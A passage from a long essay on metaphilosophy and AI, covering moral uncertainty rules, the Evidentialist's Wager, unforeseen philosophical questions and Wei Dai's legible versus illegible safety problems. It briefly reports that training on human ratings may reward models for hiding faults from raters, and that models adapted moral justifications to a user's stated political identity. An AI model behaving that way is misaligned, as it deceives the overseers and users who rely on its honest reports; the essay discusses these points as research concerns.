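If Carlsmith is right, concept extrapolation could be a small model of philosophy, and a good place for researchers to start. Several earlier cases fit it well. CDT and EDT agree about ordinary choices, so people who had met only ordinary choices couldn't tell which theory matched their idea of a rational choice, just as an algorithm couldn't tell from the labelled images whether the labels referred to the faces or the words. The two theories disagree about Newcomb's problem, as the face and the word do in an image of a smiling face with "SAD" written on it. SSA and SIA also agree as long as every hypothesis contains the same number of observers. Turing and Church extended the everyday idea of calculation in very different ways and arrived at the same functions, as one would expect if that idea has only one natural extension.

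Other philosophical work fits less well. Researchers who use ACE decide beforehand how many concepts to look for, and both concepts are already visible in the images. Dai introduced an option nobody had been considering by evaluating policies instead of acts, and Garrabrant and colleagues did the same by treating probabilities as prices that traders might exploit. Carlsmith also describes extending concepts as only one of the things philosophers do, alongside fitting the findings of different sciences into a coherent picture. An algorithm that finds every rival meaning in its data would still lack a large part of philosophical competence.

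The comparison is weakest where somebody has to choose between the rival meanings. More accurate classifiers wouldn't help with that choice. The people who made HappyFaces know whether they wanted an algorithm to read or to recognise faces, so they can settle it with one answer. But an AI that asked philosophers about Newcomb's problem would get conflicting answers. If it asked someone whether to experiment on pigs, that person might not have an answer until they thought about it, and their answer might depend on which arguments they heard first.

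Noticing the ambiguity is still valuable. An AI that recognises that its concept of manipulation has become ambiguous can slow down, choose a less persuasive approach or tell people about the difficulty. Researchers can also measure progress on this, which they can't yet do for logical counterfactuals. So concept extrapolation is a better starting point than most problems in decision theory for studying how machines handle philosophical questions. But the published successes are with images, short texts and a game, where the designers knew both meanings beforehand. Nobody has shown that the same methods find the rival meanings of a concept that people dispute.

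Even if they did, the AI would often have to act before anyone resolved the dispute. The cautious agent in CoinRun could satisfy both goals by collecting the coin and then running to the right-hand end. But a laboratory can't satisfy both sides of a dispute over whether to experiment on a pig, so it has to decide how much weight to give each view.

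## Acting under moral uncertainty

The head of a laboratory who can't decide how much pigs matter can still ask how likely each view is to be right, and how much depends on the choice if it is. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend the best-known rule for combining the two, which is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness under a moral theory is how strong the reasons for choosing it are if that theory is true. For each theory, you multiply the option's choiceworthiness by your credence in the theory (how confident you are that it is true), then add up the results:

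EC(*A*) = Σ *pᵢ* *Vᵢ*(*A*).

Here *pᵢ* is your credence in theory *i*, and *Vᵢ*(*A*) is the choiceworthiness of option *A* under that theory. Pascal used the same kind of sum to divide the stakes, but he summed over the possible results of a round instead of over moral theories.

The rule can favour an option that is certainly not the best. Suppose Susan can give a drug to a human patient, give it to a chimpanzee, or divide it between them. She thinks it equally likely that chimpanzees' welfare matters a great deal and that it doesn't matter at all. Giving all of it to the human is extremely wrong under the first view, giving all of it to the chimpanzee is extremely wrong under the second, and dividing it is slightly wrong under both. If an extreme wrong counts as −10, a slight one as −1, and an option that isn't wrong as 0, dividing the drug has an expected choiceworthiness of −1, and each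 of the other options has −5. So Susan should divide it.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord point out that people can bet sensibly on a digit of pi they haven't calculated, even though a claim about that digit is simply true or false. A moral theory is also simply true or false, rather than a matter of chance like a coin toss, but that needn't stop people from deciding sensibly when they are unsure of it. The three also describe a woman who refuses to eat any animal that is a person but isn't sure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether she is unsure because she doesn't know what chickens experience or because she doesn't know what makes something a person. It would be strange if she had to find out which before she could decide whether to eat chicken.

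### No common scale

Suppose the head of the laboratory has a credence of 0.6 in a theory under which the experiment on the pig is right, and 0.4 in a theory under which it is wrong. Under each theory, the better option scores 10 and the worse one 0. Going ahead has an expected choiceworthiness of 0.6 × 10 = 6, and cancelling has 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the experiment should go ahead.

If we double all the numbers for the second theory, cancelling scores 0.4 × 20 = 8, and the answer is reversed. But the second theory hasn't changed, because the options are still in the same order and the differences between them are still in the same proportions. We have only changed the units, as when we convert a temperature difference from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Cancelling scores higher whenever one unit of the second theory is worth more than 1.5 units of the first, and neither theory fixes this exchange rate.

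Real theories raise the same difficulty. Killing one person to save fifty is wrong under a theory of rights and required under utilitarianism, but it is hard to say which theory gives the choice higher stakes. Other theories may rank acts without having units to measure the gaps between them. On MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's reading of Kant, murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to help someone, but there is no fact about which gap is larger. They report that the philosopher Derek Parfit called the lack of comparisons "fatal" to the project. They propose using different rules depending on how much information the theories provide.

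### Favourites, votes and bargains

The simplest way to avoid comparing theories is to follow the one you think most likely, but which one that is depends on how finely you divide them. Suppose Tracy is 98% confident that benefits to worse-off people count for more, but divides that confidence equally among 98 versions of this view, which differ slightly about how much more. She gives the remaining 2% to utilitarianism. Each version gets only 1%, so utilitarianism is the theory she thinks most likely, and this approach requires her to follow it even when what it recommends is wrong according to all 98 versions.

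She could instead choose the option most likely to be right, but this ignores how the other options compare. In one of MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's examples, a judge is almost sure that a defendant is innocent, but a crowd will riot and kill several people if she acquits him today. She can convict, order a retrial or acquit. They propose the Borda count, a voting rule in which an option gets one point from each theory for every option it beats. They multiply the points by the judge's credences, in percent:

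| Option | Utilitarianism (35%) | Common-sense morality (34%) | Duty-based theory (31%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convict | 2 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Retrial | 1 | 2 | 1 | 134 |
| Acquit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 96 |

Convicting is the option most likely to be right, but it is the worst option under theories that together hold 65% of the judge's credence. The Borda count favours a retrial, which ranks first or second under every theory.

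Voting theorists often prefer rules that elect any candidate who beats every other in a head-to-head vote. A retrial wins by that standard too. But when the voters are moral theories, every such rule can lead you to a choice that is worse by a theory's standards because you became more confident in that theory. The Borda count avoids this problem.

Its own weakness is that adding an option nobody would choose can change which option wins. In the pig example, going ahead gets 60 points and cancelling gets 40. A third option might be to cancel and also waste some paper, which is slightly worse than just cancelling under both theories. With that option added, going ahead gets 60 × 2 = 120 points, but cancelling gets 60 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 140 and wins.

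Where theories have units but no common scale, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord would rescale each theory's numbers to have the same variance, so that every theory has equal influence before weighting by credence. Applying this only to the two options in the pig example makes the stakes equal, so the theory with the larger credence always wins. The rescaling therefore ignores what may have been a real difference in importance.

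Nick Bostrom and others suggested imagining a parliament in which moral theories are the delegates, an idea that *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024) develops. In an earlier version of that paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replaced the debate with a formula from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining. You choose the option, or lottery over options, that maximises

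(*V*₁ − *d*₁)^*p*₁ × (*V*₂ − *d*₂)^*p*₂ × …,

where *dᵢ* is how good the outcome would be under theory *i* if the delegates failed to agree. Doubling one theory's numbers multiplies the result for every option by the same amount, so the winner stays the same and no common scale is necessary. But the bargaining is imaginary, so somebody has to decide what failure would mean.

In one of their cases, Jenny must choose between killing one person and letting two die, and between giving $1 million to homeless people and spending it on preventing human extinction. She is evenly split between two theories. Under the utilitarian theory, killing is slightly better and the extinction work is much better. Under the common-sense theory, killing is much worse and helping the homeless is slightly better. On scales from −10 to 10, letting two die and funding the extinction work scores 9 under both theories.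 If failure to agree would score −10 under both, this compromise wins easily because it gains 19 under each.

But if Jenny considers the two choices separately, the formula requires her to toss a fair coin for each. She then scores 0 on average under both theories, which is much worse than 9. Since nobody can plan all their choices at once, this is a serious defect. Maximising expected choiceworthiness, with the same numbers on a common scale, leads to the compromise whether she considers the choices together or separately.

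Bargaining explains why many people like to divide their donations. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* discusses a proposal that a donor torn between two theories should give 60% of her earnings to global health charities. If each extra dollar does equal good, maximising expected choiceworthiness favours giving everything to one cause, unless the two are tied. Nash's formula can favour dividing the money in proportion to the donor's credences, but it rates this no better than tossing a weighted coin to decide which cause gets everything. Most people who divide their donations would probably disagree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred a version of expected choiceworthiness in 2019, but by 2024 they considered the question open.

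### When a tiny credence takes over

Critics call a rule fanatical if it allows a theory you hardly believe to determine what you do because so much would be at stake if the theory were true. The philosopher Brian Weatherson compares some arguments from moral uncertainty to Pascal's wager on God, and distrusts anyone who demands obedience as soon as you admit there is any chance they are right.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord share this distrust, but argue that their rule is less easily exploited than it seems. They consider Peter Singer's argument that people in rich countries who don't give much of their income to the very poor act as wrongly as someone who walks past a drowning child. When they wrote, saving a child's life through charity cost about $3,200. Most people think it would be wrong to let a child drown to save $3,200, and perhaps even if paying gave the child only a one-in-ten chance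 of survival. So if Singer is right, keeping the money is at least ten times as bad as giving it away is if he is wrong. Someone with a credence of 10% in Singer's view should therefore give. The intuition is much weaker at a one-in-a-hundred chance, so someone with a credence below 1% may be entitled to keep the money. A donor has to work out how plausible Singer's argument is, which takes ordinary moral philosophy.

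This helps when the stakes differ by a factor of ten or a hundred, but not when they differ by much more. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects feel nothing. About 10 billion billion insects are alive at any one time, more than a billion for every person. Even with a one-in-a-million chance that insects suffer as people do, the expected number of suffering insects would be over a thousand times the human population. Under the rule, she should devote her life to helping insects, even though she thinks this is almost certainly worthless.

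Bargaining reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose you are 99% confident in one theory, and by its standards failing to agree would be a thousand times worse than giving way. Its imaginary delegate then needs a deal so badly that the theory with a 1% credence can get everything it favours. It is also unclear whether one should avoid fanaticism completely. The philosopher Nick Beckstead argues that any rule that does so is too timid, because it sometimes refuses an arbitrarily large increase in the possible gain to avoid an arbitrarily small drop in its probability. Expected-value reasoning about ordinary facts faces the same dilemma.

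### The Evidentialist's Wager

*The Evidentialist's Wager*, by MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, applies this reasoning to the dispute between CDT and EDT. In their version of Newcomb's problem, box A contains one dose of a life-saving drug. Box B contains ten doses if a predictor expected you to take only box B, and none otherwise. The predictor is right 99% of the time.

Under EDT, taking only box B saves an expected 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives, and taking both saves 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11 = 1.1, a difference of 8.8. Under CDT, taking both always saves one more life. If your credence in EDT is only 1%, the case for taking one box has a weight of 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 and the case for taking both has a weight of 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, so you should take both.

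But the universe may contain many people who reason like you and face similar choices. Under EDT, your choice is evidence about theirs. Suppose your taking one box raises the probability that each of *N* other people will do so by one percentage point. Each of them adds 0.088 expected lives to the stakes under EDT, so taking one box is better if

0.01 × (8.8 + 0.088*N*) > 0.99,

that is, if *N* is greater than 1,025. Under CDT these people make no difference, because you can't affect what they do. Bostrom estimates that Earth alone could sustain 10 million billion future lives, so MacAskill and colleagues consider 1,025 a modest requirement. They conclude that an altruist who is almost certain of CDT should usually act as EDT recommends. The argument is only for altruists, since a selfish person has no stake in strangers' boxes.

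The problem of a common scale is much easier here. CDT and EDT are both rules for pursuing whatever you value, and they differ only about which probabilities to use, so a life saved can count equally under both. A common scale doesn't guarantee that the stakes are higher under EDT. For example, suppose the boxes contain money for charity, $10,000 in one and possibly $20,000 in the other, and your evil twin faces the same choice with half the amounts. He will choose as you do, but will give his money to an organisation that undoes the charity's work. He lowers the stakes under EDT from $9,600 to $4,800, while under CDT they remain $10,000.

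Some people doubt that EDT deserves even 1% credence. One forum discussion of the Wager begins with the principle that a theory should get no credence if it clearly gives the wrong answer to any problem. A participant replied that this standard might leave us with no decision theory. That seems right, given how many strange cases philosophers have invented for each theory.

More worryingly, if the universe is infinite, then on some accounts of how to compare infinite amounts of value, any credence in EDT above zero is enough for the Wager to succeed. MacAskill and colleagues present this as an extension of their argument, but it is a pure case of fanaticism, and someone could reasonably treat it as a reason to doubt the method.

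They also argue that it is hard to do without some form of hedging. Suppose that, before choosing a box, you can pay $5 for a book from the year 10,000 that proves which decision theory is correct. Under CDT, buying the book and then taking both boxes is worse than just taking both, and under EDT, buying it and then taking one box is worse than just taking one. So if you should do whatever the correct theory recommends, you should never buy the book, which seems reckless when lives are at stake.

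The extension from ethics to decision theory shows that this is a fairly general way to act before a philosophical question is settled. It requires a list of rival answers, a credence in each, and some way to measure what is at stake. It works better for CDT and EDT, which share a scale, than for the moral theories it was designed for. It can't yet help with logical counterfactuals, because nobody has a satisfactory set of rival answers. It also doesn't help settle the original question, since an altruist who takes one box because of the Wager has learned nothing about whether EDT is true.

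### Uncertainty about uncertainty

If you are uncertain between causal and evidential decision theory, you should presumably also be uncertain about how to weigh them. Some philosophers think you should just follow your favourite theory, and it would be rash to give that view no credence. You then need a further rule for weighing these approaches, and you could be uncertain about that rule too. MacAskill and colleagues call this regress a major challenge and assume, without proof, that it has a solution.

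Philip Trammell showed that the regress sometimes leads to a definite answer. Suppose an act is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, and you are evenly split between two rules for valuing it. A neutral rule values the act at its average, 1/2. A cautious rule values it at 1/4, midway between the average and the worst case. You don't know which answer to use, so you apply both rules to these two answers and get 3/8 and 5/16. A third round gives 11/32 and 21/64. The gap shrinks to a quarter each time, and both answers approach 1/3. You can therefore value the act at 1/3 without knowing which rule is right.

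This requires all the rules to use one scale, which is a strong assumption given the difficulties with comparing theories. It can also go wrong if one of the rules is uncompromising. Suppose an act has a 99% chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth 0, and you have a credence of 99% in the neutral rule and 1% in a rule based only on the worst case. The neutral rule values the act at 0.99 in the first round, 0.9801 in the second, and 1% less in each round after that, while the other rule always values it at 0. After more than 900 rounds, the act looks worse than one that is certain to be worth 0.0001, so a small credence has again determined the result, this time without any large stakes.

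MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord suggest stopping at the first level where you have no doubts, which everyone reaches eventually, if only because people stop considering higher levels. One objection is that this rule applies to you whether or not you believe in it. They reply that the same is true of any rule, even "deal with moral uncertainty however you like".

Weatherson and the philosopher Elizabeth Harman reject the project because they think what you should do depends on which moral theory is true, not on how confident you are in the false ones. Harman argues that people who believe a wrong act is required don't care enough about what makes it wrong, so their sincerity doesn't excuse them. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord agree that certainty would not have excused Hitler, but they say Susan did her best to find out whether chimpanzees matter and then avoided the risk of a serious wrong.

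Weatherson argues from a case about self-interest. Bob could visit an art gallery on his way home. He knows he won't enjoy the paintings, and he doubts that seeing beautiful things is good for him in itself, though he isn't certain. Weatherson thinks Bob makes no mistake if he goes straight home. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord answer that a gallery visit takes time he could spend enjoying himself. They say that if he had two equally easy routes home and only one passed beautiful buildings, it would make sense to take that one, in case seeing them is good for him.

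Weatherson and Harman's view avoids the regress and may be right about what makes an act wrong, but engineers can't program an AI to do what is right if they don't know what that is. In *The AI-design regress*, Robinson (2025) argues that designers face a regress too, because people disagree both about which moral decisions an AI should make and about how to choose a method for making them. Robinson finds the existing proposals for where to stop the regress either too arbitrary or too difficult to implement, and offers a new one.

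### Credences in language models

To make a language model hedge between moral theories, an engineer would need to find or create stable credences in it. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of research that applies psychological tests to such models, reports that they generally lean towards consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, and towards avoiding harm. But it also describes studies that found their moral beliefs inconsistent, and one in which models adapted their moral justifications to a political identity mentioned in the prompt. In the original pig example, a change of wording would reverse the decision if it lowered the first credence from 0.6 to 0.45 and raised the other to 0.55.

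*Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) measures a different kind of uncertainty, about which moral values a text expresses. It draws on more than 250,000 human annotations of over 100,000 texts, and treats disagreement between annotators as information instead of assuming that each text has one correct label. In more than a million queries, leading models were about as accurate as the best human annotators. The models missed fewer moral values but reported slightly more that weren't there. Recognising that a speech appeals to loyalty is useful, but it doesn't settle how much weight loyalty deserves.

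Even a model with stable, sensible credences could weigh only the theories it had. Suppose it divides all its credence between CDT and EDT and meets Omega after the coin has landed tails. Both theories recommend refusing to pay, so a model hedging between them would refuse whatever their weights. MacAskill and colleagues note that their Wager also works for functional decision theory, but nobody could have given that theory any weight before someone thought of it.

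## Questions nobody has thought of yet

Philosophers fail to foresee questions as well as theories. A critic of the problem-first approach can turn this into an argument against working from a list:

1. Important philosophical questions keep appearing, including some that able people could have asked much earlier.
2. AI will make them appear faster, because it will put people and machines in situations that nobody has been in before.
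3. Some of these questions will demand action before anyone has had time to study them.
4. A system equipped only with answers to earlier questions will have no reliable way to answer new ones.
5. Such a system will therefore get some important questions wrong.

If the argument is sound, it applies to any list, including the one Dai published in 2019, no matter how long the list or how good the answers.

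### Questions that came late

The first premise has good historical support. Newcomb's problem did not appear in print until 1969, when the philosopher Robert Nozick published it, but Pascal could have thought of it. He was calculating expected values in 1654, and he believed in a God who could foresee his choices.

In his simulation argument, published in 2003, Nick Bostrom reasoned that if many civilisations survive long enough to run detailed simulations of their ancestors, and choose to do so, then simulated people with experiences like ours will far outnumber the originals, and we are probably simulated ourselves. Hardly anyone could have asked whether this was so before there were computers, so the argument also supports the second premise and shows that new technology can raise philosophical questions as well as answer them.

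In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky described Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks you for $5 and threatens to use powers from outside the universe to kill an enormous number of people if you refuse. You think this is almost certainly a lie, but the stranger can always name a larger number. Under Solomonoff induction, a hypothesis loses half its weight for each extra bit in its description. In some programming languages, the expression 10\*\*10\*\*100 means a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros. Its eleven characters take up 88 bits, so adding it to the threat divides the weight by about 3 × 10^26 but multiplies the number of victims by far more. Someone who maximises expected value should therefore pay.

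Commitment races, which Daniel Kokotajlo described in 2019, are more relevant to the third premise. The two players who may each commit to writing down 9 are in such a race. If one stops to study the problem, the other may commit first.

Dai pointed out that the people who came up with utilitarianism, Bayesian decision theory and Solomonoff induction all missed problems that others later found in those ideas. Pascal's mugging, which affects the last two, came more than forty years after Solomonoff's work. Dai was arguing with a researcher who hoped to solve the philosophical problems of building a safe AI. Dai worried more that the researcher would reach a wrong answer and think it was right than that the attempt would fail and waste the donors' money.

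These examples are better evidence that people notice some questions late than that those questions matter. Pascal's mugging, for instance, hasn't caused anyone a real loss. All four examples also belong to decision theory or anthropics, which were already on Dai's list, so a list of broad headings can cover questions that its author didn't foresee. But the headings don't answer those questions, and someone who had settled the dispute between CDT and EDT still wouldn't know how to respond to the mugger.

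The fourth premise is true of answers but less clearly true of methods. Pascal's rule gives the right division of the stakes for games he never considered, and comparing policies instead of acts deals with several puzzles that had looked unrelated. People who favour the problem-first approach hope for more solutions like these. But even a very successful method can go wrong in a new case. Maximising expected value is the most successful method in this history, and it makes people who use it vulnerable to Pascal's mugger.

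### Five ways to get the answers

In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), Dai argues that the difficulty of philosophy is a separate reason to worry about AI. A good long-term future seems to require correct answers to many questions that people find very hard. At first, Dai saw only the three ways to get these answers described in the 2013 post: program in the answers, program in an explicit method, or have the AI learn from human philosophers.

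Other people had since suggested two more. Everyone could agree to halt technological progress after building AI but before settling space, and then spend thousands or even millions of years on philosophy. Or AIs could obey their users, and users who cared about philosophy could rely on their AIs to protect them and get them a fair share of the universe until they found the answers. These suggestions made Dai slightly more optimistic, but competition, coordination failures and human weaknesses still made it hard to see how any of the five could succeed without something going wrong.

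Only the first of the five requires anyone to foresee the questions, so the argument against working from a list doesn't apply to the other four. The last two mainly require time.

### Problems that leaders can't see

Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, explains how safety research could use up that time. A problem is legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it and see that it is unsolved, and illegible if it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. Dai assumes that leaders are unlikely to release an AI while a legible problem remains unsolved, but may well release one while an illegible problem remains.

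Suppose leaders know about five problems and won't release the AI until researchers have solved them all, but they don't know about three others. If researchers solve the five in four years instead of ten, the AI comes out six years earlier, leaving six fewer years to work on the other three. Solving legible problems, the ones leaders recognize, can therefore do harm. But if someone convinces the leaders that one of the other three is real, they will wait for that one to be solved too. This is why Dai considers making a problem legible almost as good as solving it.

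Dai came to this view while trying to explain why the news that Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic felt unexpectedly bad. Dai had repeatedly called for more philosophers to work on AI safety, but realised that the real wish was for them to work on illegible problems, starting by making those problems visible to others.

This changes the job that Dai's 2019 list seemed to set. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who now works on AI alignment, seriously considered working on questions like those on the list but decided they were too hard. Understanding even one of them requires thinking deeply about at least ten papers, and making progress probably requires writing a book. Derek Parfit spent decades on *On What Matters*, an attempt to settle the main questions of ethics, and convinced very few of his colleagues. In population ethics, proofs show that every possible theory has some implication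 that people dislike. Dai agreed that many of the problems were probably not the best use of one person's time. Explaining to a policymaker why a problem is still open takes much less work than solving it.

One reader doubted that leaders would stop even for a legible problem. The Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot Grok caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler". The same reader suspected that people neglect many illegible problems for good reason, and asked for examples that had turned out to be important. Another reader was more worried that work on legible problems makes the illegible ones worse. The main example was training models on human ratings of their answers, which presumably also rewards them for hiding faults from the raters.

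Dai also considered an argument from Paul Christiano, who helped develop that training method. Christiano argued that some legible problems may have to be worked on first, because people who learn to align today's models gain skills they will need to align models too capable for humans to check. If so, a rule against working on legible problems would also delay work on some illegible ones.

A question that nobody has thought of is as illegible as a problem can be. Philosophers can tell policymakers that such questions probably exist, but they can't explain what the questions are. Dai suggested that the most important illegible problem might be that leaders don't realise they shouldn't decide on the basis of legible problems alone. A follow-up post, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, lists "the problem of illegible problems". A leader who accepted Dai's point would have a reason to be cautious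 but still couldn't tell when it was safe to proceed.

### Taking the next few steps

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith agrees that a good future probably depends on correct answers about consciousness, decision theory and the nature of ethics, but denies that people have to find those answers now, or even know which procedure would lead to them. In Carlsmith's view, people need only take the next few steps well. They have never known where history was taking them, and Carlsmith doesn't think advanced AI changes this.

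On this view, the first step is to build AIs that follow instructions and don't turn against people. We don't need subtle philosophy to recognise that an AI mustn't kill everyone or escape its owners' control. AIs that follow instructions safely could then help people with harder questions, including how to build later AIs that do philosophy well. People constantly make philosophical mistakes and carry on, and Carlsmith considers a mistake catastrophic only if it sends them down the wrong path more or less permanently.

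This is a good reply to anyone who thinks people need a complete list of answers before they can safely build AI. But Carlsmith allows for exceptions besides manipulation. Early decisions about settling space or governing the world could make wrong answers permanent, and a bad decision theory could be disastrous in a conflict or a negotiation. A new question might be one of these exceptions, so somebody would have to judge, before studying it, whether it can wait.

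### Separating metaphilosophy from control

Christiano gave a different reply in September 2016. In *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, Armstrong (2016) argued that an AI that learns what people want by observing them would have to do moral philosophy as a human would, even in a completely transformed world. In the comments, Dai worried that philosophy would be one of the last activities to benefit from AI. Computers had so far helped most with activities that people understand mathematically, such as chess, scientific calculation and finding proofs, but nobody understands what people are doing when they try to work out their values, or how to recognise a correct answer.

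Christiano proposed treating this as a problem of technology outpacing philosophy, separate from "AI control", the problem of keeping AIs under human direction. People had argued that designers needed to answer many philosophical questions before building an AI, because building it would lock in the answers. But an AI that people can keep correcting need not lock in anything. It may only have to understand what keeps people safe while they think, not what they will eventually conclude.

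Christiano accepted that philosophical mistakes could do harm in the meantime. People might bargain badly, or accept too much risk of extinction for the sake of speed. But he tentatively expected the total harm to be modest over the next "subjective century", and thought Dai overestimated how far philosophy would fall behind. If AI made a century of events happen in ten years, though, human philosophers would have only ten years to respond to them.

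Dividing the research this way makes sense, since someone can work on how to switch off an AI without having a view on Newcomb's problem. Dai did not want to discourage Christiano's work, and worried more about researchers who gave policymakers the impression that no further difficulties existed. Controlling AI gives people a chance to do the philosophy later, but they still have to do it.

### Leaving it to wiser successors

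In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov, who devised counterfactual mugging, suggested that much of the philosophical work could wait until after AI. Designers could define an AI's goal in terms of what uploads (computer copies of human minds) would conclude after long thought. The designers wouldn't need to know the conclusions, but they would have to define the AI's values generally enough to represent philosophical progress that nobody expects.

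It is hard to leave room in advance for questions nobody has thought of yet. A designer in 1950 who wanted to allow for future decision theories would probably have left room for new ways to rank acts, but would have been much less likely to leave room for updateless decision theory (UDT), which ranks policies.

Some of Dai's acquaintances rely on plans of this sort. According to *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, one is fairly confident that the first developer of human-level AI will have a big lead, and that an aligned AI could then quickly create uploads to take over the philosophical questions. Another has an idea for making AI philosophically competent and is pretty sure it will work, but has been too busy to publish it.

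Thornley hopes instead for AI assistants that have no philosophical opinions they want to act on. Such an assistant could set out all the possible views on a question, the most serious objections to each, the replies to those objections, and so on. Human philosophers spend whole careers working out a small part of this, and later philosophers can't fully trust even that part.

Dai replied that the map grows exponentially. If every argument has three replies, there are 59,049 arguments at the tenth level. Someone has to judge which are worth following, and philosophers who have read the same literature often disagree about what it shows. People who couldn't read the whole map in time would be tempted to let the AI decide for them.

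An obedient assistant also helps only with questions that somebody asks. Thornley agreed that philosophers should make these problems legible, but mainly because people would then be more likely to use future AIs to solve them. He doubted that this would slow AI development, and thought there was a big chance it would continue even with today's technical safety problems unsolved. If he is right, it is worth explaining that there may be unforeseen questions, even if no company delays a release as a result.

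Bentham's Bulldog would go further than Thornley, and told Forethought that handing high-stakes decisions to AI is the most likely route to a great future. The interview also covered whether people could tell that an AI was better than any human at philosophy. Handing over a decision before they could tell would be a gamble. Dai's more modest hope faces a similar difficulty. In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, Dai feels somewhat hopeless about explaining every problem to the relevant people, and suggests that future AI advisers might understand them. But many of the problems are philosophical, so the advisers would already need to be good at philosophy.

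### What can't wait

One imagined dialogue shows how deferring could go wrong. Two copies of an AI share people's goals, excel at everything that has objective feedback, and have made the world safe. They are considering whether to cooperate with distant AIs they can't communicate with, based on predictions about how those AIs reason. One copy estimates a 0.213 probability that a certain kind of distant AI makes decisions the way it does. The other asks why it trusts the principles behind that estimate. The first answers that they have worked well before, but it needs principles to decide what counts as working well.

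The AIs think of asking more copies of themselves to reflect on this, then realise that people left the question to them. Finally, they look up what their developers thought in 2030 and plan to work out what the developers would have thought under better conditions. But they can't say what would make the conditions better.

People face the same regress and still make decisions, usually because they stop asking. The AIs would presumably stop somewhere too. The danger is that they would stop somewhere people wouldn't endorse on reflection, and nobody could show this by experiment. An AI can be very good at tasks with checkable answers, and have no wish to seize power, without sharing people's ideas of what counts as good evidence or a terrible mistake. If it helps to design its successors, they may inherit its ideas. So even a decision that could wait for centuries may depend on the attitudes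 of the first AIs that people trust with it.

An AI's attempts to be careful can also backfire. Suppose it commits to doing whatever the wisest version of itself would have wanted, and defines that version as one with its current hypotheses and way of setting probabilities, but unlimited time to think. If it later concludes that probabilities are the wrong way to represent some kinds of uncertainty, it will still be committed to using them.

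A better commitment would allow for discoveries like this, but nobody knows exactly which changes of mind it should allow. If it allowed all of them, it would hardly bind the AI. And in a commitment race, an AI that takes time to find the right wording may lose to a rival that settled for worse wording. This is the strongest support for the third premise, because the pressure to act comes from the structure of the problem rather than from anybody's impatience. It also means that a general ability to do philosophy is little use to an agent that has to commit before it can reason.

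In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai thinks people probably won't deal with all such risks in time unless they pause AI development, perhaps for several decades. Treating AIs well may depend on understanding consciousness, for example, and protecting people from AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy. People can already recognise both problems, but a pause long enough to solve them might still be too short for questions that arise only once the AIs exist.

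### How broad is too broad?

Someone can accept that unforeseen questions matter and still doubt that anyone can work on metaphilosophy as a subject. The reader who recommended founding a company in reply to *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* compared philosophers to physicists, who build enormous particle accelerators to get a little more evidence about the world. The recommendation has some merit for unforeseen questions, because a founder has to deal with unexpected problems every week. But a philosopher, unlike a founder, usually doesn't find out quickly which decisions were mistakes.

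The same reader suspected that there is no right way to do philosophy, just as there are no right preferences, in which case there would be nothing to solve. Dai had also considered this possibility and wished more people would study it. Another reader thought the possibility made the work more urgent. A sufficiently intelligent AI might find a single right way without help, but if there isn't one, people need to decide which ways they endorse before they delegate to anything smarter than themselves.

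Participants in a mid-2026 exchange disagreed about whether to narrow the subject. One thought Dai and others would achieve nothing unless they aimed for much less than solving every problem or finding a perfect standard of truth for everything. The same participant worried that people would use an unsolvable problem to justify policies with very large downsides, such as pausing AI. Politics and moral trade, in which people with different values each give up what matters less to them, might secure 80 or 90% of the future's value without settling every philosophical dispute.

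The other participant answered that narrowing the subject too early forces people to rely on the assumptions they wanted to question. For example, someone who decides that the important problems are the ones moral trade can handle has already taken a view about what is valuable and who gets to bargain. The participant thought metaphilosophy matters because people's ways of judging the existing plans may be badly wrong, but asked only that a few people work on it as part of a wider portfolio. The first participant agreed to that. The two still disagreed about how those few people should choose their questions.

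Both had good reasons. A researcher who tries to question every assumption at once has no way to tell whether the work is going well, and Dai's report of little progress fits this. But a narrower project can meet its goals and still miss the question that turns out to matter.

Researchers can also narrow the evidence they study without first deciding what philosophy is. One reader of Dai's 2023 post looks for episodes in which somebody became much less confused and turned an untestable question into a technical one, as Turing did with the idea of a procedure. Another would start with a set of interesting questions and see later whether they belong together. Either method is easier than studying philosophical reasoning in general, but both are limited to questions that somebody has thought to ask.

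## Is philosophical competence one ability or many?

Philosophical competence is the ability to reach good answers to questions for which no agreed method exists. An AI will cope better with a question nobody foresaw if this is a single ability that works on any question, rather than many separate ones. Similarly, someone who has learned how to multiply can work out products they have never seen, which someone who has only memorised the multiplication tables can't do.

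If philosophical competence is one ability, people who reason well about free will should usually reason well about probability too, and practice on one subject should improve their work on the other. If it is a collection of separate skills, someone could be excellent at decision theory but bad at ethics, and training in one wouldn't help with the other. It could also be a mix of general and field-specific skills. For example, philosophers in every field might need logic and careful reading, but also intuitions about cases that don't carry over from one field to the next.

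The answer matters more to the capacity-first approach than to the problem-first approach, because studying or building a general ability is only possible if one exists. A solution to a single problem, such as Pascal's rule, can be written down as a method, and people can then apply it to new problems without any talent for philosophy.

This is hard to test because researchers can't mark people's answers to Newcomb's problem. Instead, they have measured things that ought to go with competence, such as whether irrelevant details change people's judgements and how well philosophy students do on tests with known answers.

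### Philosophers and irrelevant details

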